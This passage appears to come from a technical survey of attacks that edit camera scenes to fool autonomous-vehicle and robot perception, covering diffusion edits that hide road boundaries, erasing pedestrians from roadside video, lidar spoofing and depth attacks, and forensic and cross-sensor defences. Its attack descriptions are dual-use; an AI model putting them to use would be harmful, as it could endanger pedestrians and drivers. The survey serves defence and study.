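| JPEG compression | 54% | 19% | 7% |
| Median filter | 81% | 36% | 32% |
| DiffPure | 80% | 33% | 78% |

These results support the idea that filters tuned to unnatural noise are less effective against changes that look natural. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the gap because it used PGD attacks that were not adapted to the defences. An attacker who knew about the median filter could include it in the optimisation.

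An important exception is that DiffPure removed 78% of the injected boundaries. The researchers suggest that purification smooths away the synthetic features that looked like boundaries but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real ones. Purification can therefore remove edits that look natural, at least when their features are faint. A solid, high-contrast object such as a box would presumably be harder to remove, but the study did not insert any.

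#### Realism and the missing control

Two open vision-language models, InternVL3 and Gemma 4, classified each scene by whether a driver could plausibly encounter it. They classified 79.9% and 84.4% of MIRAGE's images as plausible, respectively, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of the originals. The figures were 52.0% and 28.0% for PGD, and 8.5% and 0% for the patch.

The judges had instructions to look for noise overlays and high-frequency perturbations, which are typical of the other two attacks, and this may have favoured MIRAGE. None of the judges were human, and they agreed on individual images only slightly more often than chance would predict. The researchers attribute this to the large share of "yes" verdicts, which makes the usual measure understate agreement.

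MIRAGE redraws every image completely, which could remove detections by itself. The study has no control in which the diffusion model redraws the images without any latent change, so it is unclear how much of the 57.7% comes from the search. In a small test on three scenes, MIRAGE removed 45.5% of detections even under the tightest limit on the latent change. That would be ten of 22 detections, a total that fits all the removal percentages in that test.

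Redrawing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same process increased the number of detections when the search aimed to inject boundaries, so the goal of the search mattered. DiffPure also redraws images with a diffusion model, and it left an average of 7.89 detections in the images with the roadside patch, close to the original 8.14. But DiffPure may redraw images less strongly than MIRAGE does, so this result can't replace the missing control.

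#### The chalk trial

To test whether the effect carries over to a real road, the researchers used a car-mounted camera to record a closed road owned by their university. They ran MIRAGE on the recording, then copied the main shapes by hand onto the asphalt in chalk, without matching texture or colour, and recorded the road again.

With the removal pattern, MapTR no longer detected the central divider but still detected both edges of the road. With the injection pattern, it falsely detected a pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of boundary on the right. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They tried one pattern for each goal and did not compare them with arbitrary chalk marks, which might also confuse MapTR.

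#### Appearance and facts

MIRAGE is meant to leave the road layout unchanged, so the correct map for an altered image is still the original map. MapTR's errors are therefore failures of perception that a better network could avoid. In the chalk trial, the camera image itself was accurate because the chalk was really there.

The study supports the premise about filters but not the one about the right action. The filters also have an easier task in the study than they would against a factual scene edit. A road boundary under a misleading shadow is still in the image, so a filter that weakens the shadow can help MapTR detect the boundary. If an edit erases a pedestrian, the image no longer contains anything of the pedestrian for a filter to recover.

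Some of the injection images may come closer to falsifying facts. The judges rated how realistic the images looked, but nobody asked them where the edge of the road was. If a viewer would also see a kerb in the middle of the lane, the image shows a false layout and MapTR has mapped it correctly.

### Training on edited scenes

MIRAGE suggests training on adversarial variations of the environment. This is straightforward for changes in appearance, because the right answer is known and stays the same. The developer pairs the image of a shadowed road with the true map, and the network learns to ignore the shadow. Training on colour-shifted pictures helped an image classifier in the same way in 2018. The approach also suits irrelevant objects. A planner could train on pictures with an added orange or water bottle and learn to keep refusing a dangerous task.

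When a developer trains a network on edited images, an edit that falsifies a relevant fact, such as erasing a pedestrian from a crosswalk, makes it unclear how to label the image. The label "empty" trains the network to accept the edited scene as real, while "pedestrian" trains it to report a person who isn't in the picture. Suppose a share q of the empty-looking frames in the training data are perfect erasures labeled "pedestrian". The network can't distinguish them from genuinely empty crosswalks, so its most accurate estimate is that every empty-looking crosswalk has a pedestrian with probability q. If q were one half, the car would assume a 50% chance of a pedestrian at every empty crosswalk.

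Even a small q, the probability that someone is in a crosswalk that looks empty, can make the car more careful. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, braking is worthwhile whenever q exceeds about 0.001. The car would then brake at every crosswalk that looks empty, whether or not it is under attack. Training a delivery robot to ignore inserted boxes has the opposite danger, because the robot may learn to ignore real ones.

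Edited images usually have flaws, such as a leftover shadow or a slightly different grain in the asphalt, and a network might learn to recognise them. It would then be a detector of edited images, but it would learn the flaws of the editors in its training data, and a newer editor may not share them.

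## Detecting an edit from the image alone

A forensic detector checks whether an image is an unaltered camera recording. It may therefore detect an edit that leaves the scene believable, such as the removal of a pedestrian from a crosswalk, because the edited frame can still contain generated pixels.

### Traces of an edit

Every image sensor has small, fixed differences between its pixels. One pixel always reads slightly high and its neighbour slightly low. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, works like a fingerprint. A frame I is roughly

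I = S · (1 + K) + random noise

where S is the light from the scene and K is the sensor's pattern. An analyst estimates K from many genuine frames, subtracts a smoothed copy of the suspect frame to leave only its grain, and measures how well that grain correlates with K in each region. Asphalt painted by a diffusion model does not carry the pattern, so the correlation there should be near zero.

Edits to small regions are hard to detect because a correlation measured over n pixels fluctuates by about 1/√n. Suppose genuine regions have an average correlation of 0.05. For the erased pedestrian of 4,000 pixels, the fluctuation is about 0.016, so a drop to zero stands out. For a distant pedestrian of 60 pixels, the fluctuation is about 0.13, which is too large for the drop to be noticeable. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) describes a related learned method, Noiseprint, which models a camera's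 typical noise and marks regions that do not match it.

Most diffusion editors also leave a trace when they compress a picture into a latent and decode it again. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain this trace with the law of total variance. If x is the picture and z its latent, then

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs roughly E[x | z], the average of all the images x that fit the latent z. Averaging loses mostly fine grain, which the latent is too small to record. The decoded image therefore has too little fine detail everywhere, including in the parts nobody asked the editor to change.

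An edit may leave a jump in brightness, sharpness or grain where new pixels meet old ones. The edited region can also have a different compression history from the rest of the image. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and rounds the numbers that describe them. If a camera rounds to multiples of 10 and an editor later saves the picture with rounding to multiples of 6, the original regions contain values such as 0, 12, 18, 30 and 42, but never 6, 24 or 36. A newly generated region goes through only the second rounding, so it can contain every multiple of 6. An attacker who edits frames before their first compression leaves no such difference.

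Physical errors in the image can also reveal an edit. In sunlight, lines drawn from points on objects through the matching points of their shadows should all meet at one point. A box added with its shadow at the wrong angle breaks this rule, and a shadow left behind by an erased pedestrian has no object to match. Parallel kerbs should converge on one vanishing point, and a reflection should line up with its object. These errors survive compression, but a good edit may not contain any, and an overcast street has few shadows to check.

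### Whole-image verdicts and edited regions

Some detectors give the whole image a single score for how likely it is to come from a generator. Others, called localisers, mark the pixels that they judge to be altered. Researchers often score whole-image detectors by AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image, so 0.5 is guessing. For localisers, a common score is

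F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of altered pixels correctly marked, FP the number of genuine pixels wrongly marked, and FN the number of altered pixels missed. A perfect score is 1.

In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) used six diffusion-based editors to make 271,788 edited versions of 3,124 photographs. Some versions are spliced, meaning that only the new region is pasted into the original photograph, while others are fully regenerated, so every pixel comes from the editor's decoder. The table gives average F1 scores for five existing localisers.

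| Localiser | Spliced | Fully regenerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MVSS-Net++ | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The best localisers rely on a contrast between old and new pixels, which full regeneration removes. The best whole-image detector reached an average AUC of 0.95 on fully regenerated images, but such detectors consistently fail on spliced images, so Mareen and colleagues did not report results for those.

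Nebioglu and colleagues investigated why. They took 30,000 photographs, including 12,041 street scenes, and had diffusion models replace part of each. They then restored the original pixels outside the edited region. To isolate the cause, they also made versions with other combinations of real and decoded pixels. One strong whole-image detector gave these results:

| Picture | Flagged as fake |
| --- | --- |
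| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph, encoded and decoded but not edited | 91% |
| Decoded background with the real content put back in the edited region | 88% |
| Ordinary diffusion edit | 89% |
| Generated content in the original background | 11% |

The detector relied almost entirely on the decoder's trace in the background rather than the generated content. Two commercial detection services had the same weakness. Their accuracy fell from 91.4% and 92.6% on ordinary edits to about 55% when the original background was restored (chance is 50%).

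This makes scene edits harder to detect, because masked editors routinely copy only the filled area into the original frame. B-Free, the most resistant detector in the study, was still 81.1% accurate overall on such images, but it did much worse on small edits. When the edit covered at most 5% of the image, it caught 51% of the spliced edits, compared with 95% when the decoder's trace was present. When the edit covered more than 40%, it caught 99%. The erased pedestrian covers 0.4% of the frame, so it falls in the smaller range.

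Human viewers are not a reliable backup. In a test by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 people correctly identified 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of those with original backgrounds. They also mistook 28.4% of the real photographs for edits.

### Unfamiliar editors and damaged images

Localisers can learn to find edits in fully regenerated images. Mareen and colleagues trained TruFor and MMFusion on such images, which raised the models' F1 scores to 0.78 and 0.74. But versions trained on images from one family of editors did much worse on images from the others.

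Localisers trained only on edited objects also learned to mark objects that had not been edited. In one example, an editor had changed a sign in the background, but the localiser marked an untouched tennis racket instead. Such a localiser could miss an erased pedestrian, because only an ordinary patch of road remains. Adding edits at random positions to the training data reduced the problem.

Whole-image detectors also struggle with newer editors. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 detectors, and 11 had an AUC above 0.8 on at least one of two older editors. Only four of those 11 stayed above 0.8 on every version of a newer editor.

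*PromptForge-350k* (2026) points out that most earlier datasets for localisation cover Photoshop or masked edits, not edits made from a written instruction. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with 231,000 pictures from four instruction-based editors. The edits add objects, swap them or change their appearance, but never remove them.

When Wu and colleagues trained localisers on all four editors, the best reached an F1 of 0.87 and PSCC-Net reached 0.755. These figures pool all pixels, so they are not directly comparable with those from *TGIF2*. Localisers trained on one editor performed substantially worse on the others.

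The best performer was SegFormer, a general network for outlining objects rather than a specialised forensic tool. Wu and colleagues conclude that understanding the content of a scene helps to find edits. But SegFormer may instead have scored well by predicting which object somebody would want to change, since every test picture contains an edit and the correct answer is the outline of the object named in the instruction.

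*GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 115,013 altered images of several kinds, with 11,694 set aside for testing localisers. Existing localisers did better on regions pasted from photographs than on removals and AI edits. When a localiser met an unfamiliar kind of edit, it mostly missed the altered pixels and seldom marked genuine ones as altered. A robot would therefore get no warning that the localiser was failing.

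Training on this more varied collection instead of an older one raised one localiser's average F1 on 11 outside datasets from 0.487 to 0.608. Its score rose from 0.096 to 0.643 on a dataset of AI edits that included backgrounds, but fell from 0.324 to 0.200 on an older forensic dataset.

Ordinary damage to an image weakens these detectors but doesn't disable most of them. In Wu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowered SegFormer's F1 from 0.87 to 0.83 and PSCC-Net's from 0.755 to 0.709. Blurring had a similar effect on SegFormer but cut PSCC-Net's F1 to 0.503. The detector that Nebioglu and colleagues used to isolate the decoder's trace fell from 94.2% accuracy to 80.3% after JPEG compression.

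Resizing an image weakens detection more when a generative model does it. Mareen and colleagues enlarged spliced images and shrank them back to their original size. The F1 score of the detector CAT-Net fell from 0.87 to 0.73 at worst with ordinary interpolation, but to 0.07 with a generative upscaler, which invents plausible fine detail. A robot that sharpens its camera images with such a model could destroy the evidence of an edit before a detector receives the image.

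### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can explain its verdict in words and might notice a missing shadow that a noise detector would not. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, trained one to judge whether a picture contains an edit and to draw a box around it. For each training picture, the model writes several answers, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Correctly recognising a real picture earns a fixed reward. Correctly recognising an edited one earns

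IoU = overlap of the two boxes / total area they cover together

where one box is the model's and the other is the true one. A separate network then uses the box and the written explanation to outline the altered pixels.

Udayanga and colleagues report higher detection accuracy than four existing systems on all four test collections, and the best or second-best localisation on each. Their combined score, accuracy multiplied by average IoU, was more than 46% higher than the runner-up's. However, the training data included other pictures from the same four collections, so the comparison does not show how well the model would detect edits made with a new editor. The reward depends only on the format, the verdict and the box, so a model can receive the full reward even if its explanation has nothing to do with how it found the edit.

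The two vision-language models that judged MIRAGE's road images had no such training, and they accepted most of the altered scenes. But they were told to judge plausibility, which a successful edit preserves, so this is a weak test of whether they can detect edits.

Writing an explanation for every frame would probably be too slow for a car. It is more practical for a robot whose VLM planner receives one photograph before a task, because a delay of a few seconds may not matter there.

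### Erased pedestrians with no generator

The roadside attack by Hasan and colleagues pastes background from earlier frames over each pedestrian and blends the edges, so it leaves no decoder trace. The researchers tested it on 191 daytime frames from 28 videos, at two resolutions and with two pedestrian detectors.

| Result | YOLO detector, 1280 × 720 | YOLO detector, 1920 × 1080 | Faster R-CNN detector, both sizes |
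| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian detections removed | 97.59% | 91.21% | About 87% |
| Frames with every detection removed | 94.48% | 88.96% | 70.55–74.69% |
| Whole-frame PSNR | About 40.2 dB | About 40.2 dB | Above 42.1 dB |
| PSNR inside the replaced areas | About 15.6 dB | About 15.6 dB | 25.6–26.0 dB |

The two PSNR rows differ because most of each frame is untouched. Inside the replaced areas, PSNR compares a picture of a person with a picture of the road behind them, so a low score there doesn't mean the fill looks bad. The higher score for Faster R-CNN comes from its many false detections. In those cases, the attack replaced empty background with more empty background, which changed little. The detector often reported the same nonexistent pedestrian again, which also lowered the attack's measured success.

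With the YOLO detector, finding the pedestrians took 0.036 to 0.046 seconds per frame, and replacing them took another 0.038 to 0.052. The slower detector took about twice as long to find them. Hasan and colleagues cite a limit of 0.1 seconds for safety messages between roadside equipment and vehicles, and only the faster version stays within it. They ran their tests on a data-centre graphics processor, and a roadside computer might take longer.

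The success rates are somewhat inflated because they exclude frames for which no clean background was available, and because the same detector both found the pedestrians for the attack and checked that they were gone. A different detector might still find pedestrians that this one missed.

Hasan and colleagues then gave the original and altered frames to three forensic detectors: PSCC-Net and MVSS-Net++, two of the localisers in *TGIF2*, and DeCLIP, which builds on CLIP. In this test, each detector had to classify the whole frame.

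| Forensic detector | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeCLIP | 0.50–0.55 | 0.48–0.56 | About 0.67 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.50 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.67 |
| MVSS-Net++ | About 0.50 | 0.38–0.49 | About 0.6 |

All three detectors were close to guessing. An F1 of 0.67 is consistent with this, because half the frames were altered and a detector that called every frame altered would score 2 × 191 / (2 × 191 + 191) ≈ 0.67. DeCLIP and PSCC-Net did roughly this.

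A detector that looks for traces of a generator will find none in these frames, because every copied pixel came from a camera. The sensor's fingerprint, K, does not help much either, because the camera is fixed and the attack copies each patch to the same position on the same sensor, where K is identical. The perspective is also right, and so are the light and shadows if little time has passed. Only the blended edges might differ, since averaging two frames halves the variance of their random noise. If the camera is on a moving car, an attacker would have to warp old footage or generate the missing road, and either could leave traces.

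The experiment does not rule out forensic detection of this attack. PSCC-Net and MVSS-Net++ were also among the weakest localisers on spliced diffusion edits, and Hasan and colleagues did not test CAT-Net or TruFor. PSCC-Net did far better when Wu and colleagues trained it on the kinds of edit it had to find, and Hasan and colleagues think training on this sort of footage might help. A defender who stores recent frames could also look for random noise that repeats exactly, though this means comparing frames rather than using one image alone.

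### False alarms at 30 frames per second

A detector on a robot must judge a continuous stream of frames, nearly all of them genuine. At 30 frames per second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine frames, it raises

108,000 × 0.001 = 108 false alarms an hour

or one every 33 seconds. A car with six cameras would get 648.

Suppose a car's camera records 30 frames per second, and an attacker edits three seconds of its footage once in 1,000 hours of driving. A detector that flags 90% of edited frames and wrongly flags 0.1% of unedited ones would raise 81 correct alarms and about 108,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,300 would be correct. A car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous, and a human operator would soon start ignoring the alarms.

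Current detectors have false-positive rates well above 0.1%. B-Free, the most resistant detector in Nebioglu and colleagues' tests, wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of real photographs. At that rate it would raise 2,000 to 3,000 false alarms an hour and miss about half of the small spliced edits. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more edits.

It is also hard to prove that a detector is good enough. If it raises no false alarms on n independent genuine images, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 images, and showing fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 hours takes more than 300 million.

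#### Pooling frames

Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but probably by less than the error rate for a single frame suggests. If errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur with probability 0.001³, or about once in 9,000 hours of driving. They are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and whatever confuses the detector once will probably confuse it again.

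Suppose that after one false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of causing another. The 108 false alarms an hour then come in about 11 runs averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 81% (0.9²) last at least three frames, so the car still gets about nine false alarms an hour. Likewise, if the detector misses the filled asphalt in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Pooling frames also takes time. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in three frames and 14 metres in thirty, and the detector's running time adds to the delay. A robot arm that can pause before moving can wait longer. Even a prompt, correct alarm reveals only that the image is false and doesn't restore a pedestrian removed by the edit, so the agent still needs a safe response that doesn't depend on that camera.

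#### Processing inside the camera

A detector could mistake a camera's own processing for tampering. Many cameras smooth out noise, sharpen edges, correct lens distortion and fill in dead pixels. Some combine several exposures, and noise reduction for video may mix in pixels from earlier frames, much as Hasan and colleagues' attack does.

The closest measurement comes from Nebioglu and colleagues, who tested four detectors on unedited photographs that had only been passed through an encoder and decoder. The detectors wrongly flagged between 61% and 94% of them. Mareen and colleagues cite work in which harmless generative processing also triggered whole-image detectors. A camera that uses a neural network to compress or clean up its images could therefore cause a false alarm on almost every frame.

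A robot's owner knows exactly which camera the robot uses, which is one advantage over an analyst examining pictures from the internet. The owner can record many hours of genuine footage from that camera, measure its sensor pattern and train the detector to recognize the camera's normal processing. The owner would have to repeat this work whenever a software update changed that processing.

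## Checking the camera against independent evidence

A robot that detects a false image needs another source of evidence to find out what is in front of it. The same evidence can also expose an edit that leaves no flaws in the image. An attacker who erases a pedestrian from a camera frame changes only the frame, so the pedestrian still reflects laser light, appears to other cameras and would stop a robot's arm. Such evidence is useful only if the attacker can't falsify it along with the image.

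### A second camera

If an attacker edits one camera's feed, a second camera with an overlapping view still shows the pedestrian. An attacker who can reach both feeds has to make the two false images agree. An object at distance Z appears at slightly different positions in two side-by-side cameras, and the difference in pixels is

disparity = f · b / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the cameras. With f = 1,000 and b = 0.3 metres, a person 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If an attacker adds a false person with a disparity of 23 pixels, the cameras place that person 13 metres away, while the feet touch the road at a point 15 metres away.

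Erasing a person from two camera images leaves no object that could be in the wrong position, but the filled-in areas must still show the same road. An editor that fills each image separately may paint a crack in one and smooth asphalt in the other, a mismatch similar to that between the objects in Majumdar and colleagues' two camera views.

*AD²* tests a learned detector that compares images from three overlapping cameras over two successive frames. In a simulated test of 4,450 samples, it detected every attack with no false alarms, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. However, it had trained on the same three kinds of attack, and none of them is a scene edit. They were blur, coloured strips, and faint noise that makes an object detector report objects. In the examples shown, each attack also affects all three cameras, so the detector may have learned what blur and strips look like rather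 than how to spot disagreement between views. The attackers did not know about the detector.

The test also had too few unattacked samples to rule out frequent false alarms. There were none in 1,780 samples, which puts the usual 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 3/1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would allow up to about 120 false alarms an hour.

### Lidar, radar and heat

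Lidar times the echoes of its own laser pulses and does not use the camera's lens, sensor or cable, so at the crosswalk it would return a person-sized cluster of points where the edited image shows bare asphalt. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It works better in fog and measures speed directly, but it locates objects less precisely.

Many self-driving systems already combine camera and lidar data into one estimate, a step called fusion, but this does not necessarily raise an alarm when the sensors conflict. In *AD²*, the driving model Transfuser received untampered lidar data, yet its driving score on one route fell from 100 to 5.4 when the stronger version of the noise attack altered every camera frame.

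Fusion can also fail when the camera is right and the lidar is wrong. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used a laser to make a lidar register strong false echoes very close to itself. The lidar kept these echoes instead of the weaker ones from a real pedestrian. The driving software ignores anything that close to the sensor, so it discarded the false echoes too, leaving no points where the pedestrian stood.

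They simulated the loss of these points in recorded driving data and tested three fusion models:

| Fusion model | Pedestrians detected, no attack | Pedestrians detected, all their lidar points removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% |
| AVOD | 80% | 3% |
| Autoware | 63% | 0% |

The attack did not alter the camera images, which still showed the pedestrians. But Autoware's method accepts an object only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half, so it rejects a pedestrian that either sensor fails to detect. A cross-check would have flagged this mismatch between camera and lidar as a warning.

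The removal also worked on real hardware, though under easy conditions. With a lidar on a car moving at about 5 kilometres per hour, the attack removed at least 90% of a traffic cone's points 92.7% of the time. It reached up to 10 metres outdoors and weakened with distance. In a driving simulator, hiding an obstacle for only 40% of the journey could be enough to make the car hit it.

Cao and colleagues proposed two ways to detect the missing points. The first checks for false shadows in the lidar data. It caught 91.2% of attacks, with false alarms on 17.5% of normal data. The second uses the horizontal angles of the returns and caught every attack, with false alarms on 0.02% of normal data. At ten scans per second, that is about seven false alarms an hour.

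A system that accepts an object when either sensor reports it is hard to blind, but an attacker can stop it by faking an object in one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree makes phantoms harder to create, but lets an attacker hide a real object by blinding only one sensor. CARLO, an existing defence against phantom objects, made it easier to hide real ones by removing lidar points. When a few of a pedestrian's points survived the attack, CARLO could misclassify them as a phantom and discard them. With CARLO, the attacker had to blank out an average of only 2.7 degrees of the lidar's view to hide a pedestrian, compared with 3.34 degrees without it.

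Camera and lidar can also disagree when there is no attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that use mirrors to mislead lidar, warns that a simple consistency check could cause dangerous false alarms. In low light, a camera may miss an obstacle that lidar detects clearly, and a check that gives priority to the camera would discard the real obstacle. A reflective road sign can appear bright in the camera image but return few lidar points.

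The study suggests a thermal camera as a further check. A phantom gives off no heat, so the camera records only the background temperature. An erased pedestrian should also be detectable, because the person's body heat would appear where the edited image shows only asphalt.

An attacker may also falsify two sensors together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes adding a false object to both lidar and camera data by injecting lidar points at a chosen place while projecting light that the camera records at the matching pixels. The geometry that the car uses to align its sensors also determines which pixels match. To remove a real object from both, an attacker could in principle combine a lidar removal attack with an edited camera image, and both sensors would then show the crosswalk as empty. This would require access to the camera feed as well as a laser beside the road.

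An attacker can fool lidar with physical objects instead of a laser. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider objects placed on or near the road so that a detector misses a vehicle ahead. Their defence estimates the vehicle's surface and removes the misleading points before detection.

### Measured depth and estimated depth

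Monocular depth estimation uses a neural network to estimate the distance to each point in a single image, based on cues such as perspective and the size of familiar objects. Editing the image changes this estimate but not a distance measured by lidar.

Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road is level and points towards a pedestrian 15 metres away. The line of sight to the pedestrian's waist, 1 metre above the road, drops by half a metre over that distance. If an attacker erases the pedestrian, the same line continues until it meets the road 45 metres away. The image then implies a distance of 45 metres at that pixel, while lidar still measures 15. At the pedestrian's feet the two distances are almost equal, so comparing them there gives little evidence of the edit.

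*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison against recapture attacks, in which someone displays a false picture and photographs it with a trusted camera. In the paper's example, the attacker erased a wallet from a photograph, showed the result on a television and took a picture of the screen. The system groups the measured points into surfaces, then checks whether the estimated depths in the same region also form a single surface. The television picture fails this check because the displayed scene appears to have depth, although the screen is flat.

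The test covered 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes. With an iPhone 14 Pro, the system detected 94.81% of recaptures. With a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, whose depth sensor works differently, it detected 74.03% and wrongly flagged 17.78% of ordinary scenes. The reported false-alarm rate for the iPhone is 0.02%, but a single error in 44 scenes would be 2.3%, so the figure is probably the fraction 0.02, or about 2%. In a separate test, 43 people tried to tell recaptured photographs from originals and were right 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing.

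The method is too slow for a moving robot in its current form. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2026), a later article on the system, reports that estimating depth took 0.28 seconds for an iPhone picture and comparing the surfaces took another 69 seconds, using unoptimised code on one processor thread. The phones' depth sensors reached only about 8 metres, though those on self-driving cars reach much further. The system can't detect a picture of a flat wall shown on a flat screen, or a 3D model whose shape matches its appearance. The researchers did not test images edited after capture.

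*Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses printed images to get past some recapture detectors, both depth-based and image-only. The paper also proposes a defence that uses a sensor found in modern phone cameras, which records two slightly different views through one lens. Using depth from those views, the defence caught every recapture in the researchers' tests and rejected no genuine image.

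Attackers can also attack the depth estimate itself. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a diffusion model to design natural-looking objects that change the estimated distance to a target elsewhere in the scene. The method disturbs parts of a picture to find where changes most affect the target's estimated depth. It then generates an object there, using gradients from the depth network to move the estimate towards λ times its original value. With λ = 1.5, the aim would be to make a car 20 metres ahead appear 30 metres away. The attack also worked with printed objects in a real scene.

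If a car also has lidar, a wrong depth estimate from the camera should conflict with the distance the lidar measures. A car that relies on estimated depth alone has no such check. Chen and colleagues say Tesla already uses monocular depth estimation in its production vehicles. An attacker who knows about the lidar check might try to design an edit whose estimated depth agrees with the lidar, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

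### Maps and reports from other machines

A stored map records permanent features such as kerbs, road boundaries and traffic signs. If an attacker removes a stop sign from the camera image, the car can detect the mismatch with the map. A map might also reveal the loss of road boundaries that MIRAGE caused. But it can't show whether a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, and roadworks can make a genuine image differ from the map.

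The agent also has to know where it is on the map. Many robots use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which matches sensor readings to a map while building or updating it. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack that disrupts lidar-based SLAM by injecting false points. A robot that misjudged its position would compare its camera image with the wrong part of the map.

Another car facing the crosswalk may have a clear view of the pedestrian, and an attacker who edits one car's images may have no access to the other's. But the car receiving the other's report has to decide whether to rely on it. A digital signature can show which machine sent the report, but not whether it is true. Another survey titled *SoK* (2025), on sensor attacks against self-driving vehicles, cites research on fabricated data in perception systems that vehicles share.

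An attacker can also prevent a report by erasing pedestrians from a roadside camera's video, as Hasan and colleagues did. Approaching vehicles then get no warning and can't tell whether the crosswalk is actually empty. Shared data can also spread mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that one vehicle's wrong depth estimate could affect what other vehicles conclude about the scene.

### Moving, looking again and touching

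An agent can get new evidence by moving. If a robot arm shifts its camera sideways by 5 centimetres, nearby objects move further across the picture than distant ones. The disparity formula gives the amount, where b is now the distance the camera moved. At a focal length of 600 pixels, a cup half a metre away shifts by 60 pixels and a wall 3 metres away by 10. A replayed frame would not shift at all, and the objects in a flat photograph held in front of the lens would all shift by the same amount.

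Moving the camera is a less effective check against an attacker who edits the live feed, because the real movement produces the right shifts everywhere outside the edited region and the attacker has to fake only that region. The robot can still choose a movement at random after the attack has begun, so that the attacker can't prepare the next view in advance. This would be most useful for a VLM planner that normally works from one photograph, because an attacker who has prepared one false picture of a table would need a second, consistent one from an angle the robot has only just chosen.

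Delay could also reveal the attack. If a robot turns its camera and the picture starts to move almost a second later, as it would with StreamErase, something between the camera and the policy is probably altering or delaying the frames.

Nobody appears to have tested a robot that moves on purpose to expose an edited scene. The 2026 *Scoop* article suggests a related idea for future work, comparing motion between video frames with the rotation measured by the phone's gyroscope.

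Touch gives more direct evidence at close range. A gripper that closes on a cup that was added to the image meets no resistance, and an arm that moves slowly through a space that looks empty will stop against one that was erased. The robot has to move gently enough not to break what it finds, and a car can't use this method to look for pedestrians. Touch readings can also be false, like the forged joint readings in Shen and colleagues' attack.

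### A clear image and a person-sized object

Suppose the camera's detector finds a crosswalk empty, but lidar detects a person-sized object in the middle of it. The detector may have missed a real person, the lidar may have registered something that isn't there, or an attacker may have falsified either sensor's data.

To compare these explanations, we can assume some illustrative numbers. A person is on the crosswalk on 10% of approaches. The camera's detector misses a person 2% of the time. Lidar detects a person 95% of the time, and reports a person-sized object on 0.1% of approaches when nobody is there. Attackers erase people from the camera image on one approach in a million, and add a false object to the lidar data equally often. The fusion models in the earlier table missed 20% to 37% of pedestrians without any attack, although that test required an accurate position as well as a detection.

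| Explanation | Is someone there? | Probability of this combination | Share of all such conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera's detector missed a person | Yes | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0019 | 67.8% |
| The lidar registered a false object | No | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 32.1% |
| An attacker erased a person from the image | Yes | 0.1 × 0.000001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0000001 | 0.003% |
| An attacker added an object to the lidar data | No | 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009 | 0.03% |

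Tampering is by far the least likely explanation, but the car doesn't need to identify the cause before it acts. Someone is on the crosswalk in about 68% of these conflicts. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, as assumed earlier, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds about 0.1%.

The decision stays the same even when the assumptions change a lot. If attackers erased people on 1% of approaches, the probability that someone is there would rise to 76%. If a faulty lidar reported false objects on 10% of approaches, that probability would fall to 2%, which is still about 20 times the threshold.

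The result depends on the camera's detector sometimes missing people. If it never did, a person could be there only if an attacker had erased them from the image, and the probability that someone was there would drop to about 1 in 9,500. The car would then drive on, because lidar faults are much more common than attacks. But attackers choose their targets, and a car that ignores such conflicts is an attractive one. As detectors improve, designers may therefore have to choose how the car responds to a conflict without relying on how rare attacks have been so far.

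#### Fallback behaviour

A sudden stop on a fast motorway can cause a crash from behind, so braking is not always the safest response. If hitting the object were only ten times as bad as braking hard for nothing, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%, and the 2% probability from the faulty lidar would not justify an emergency stop.

Slowing down gives the car time to collect more evidence. A car moving at speed v and braking with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. At 6 metres per second squared, that is about 16 metres from 50 kilometres per hour and about 4 metres from 25. A robot arm can usually pause and look again, unless it is holding something it could drop or spill.

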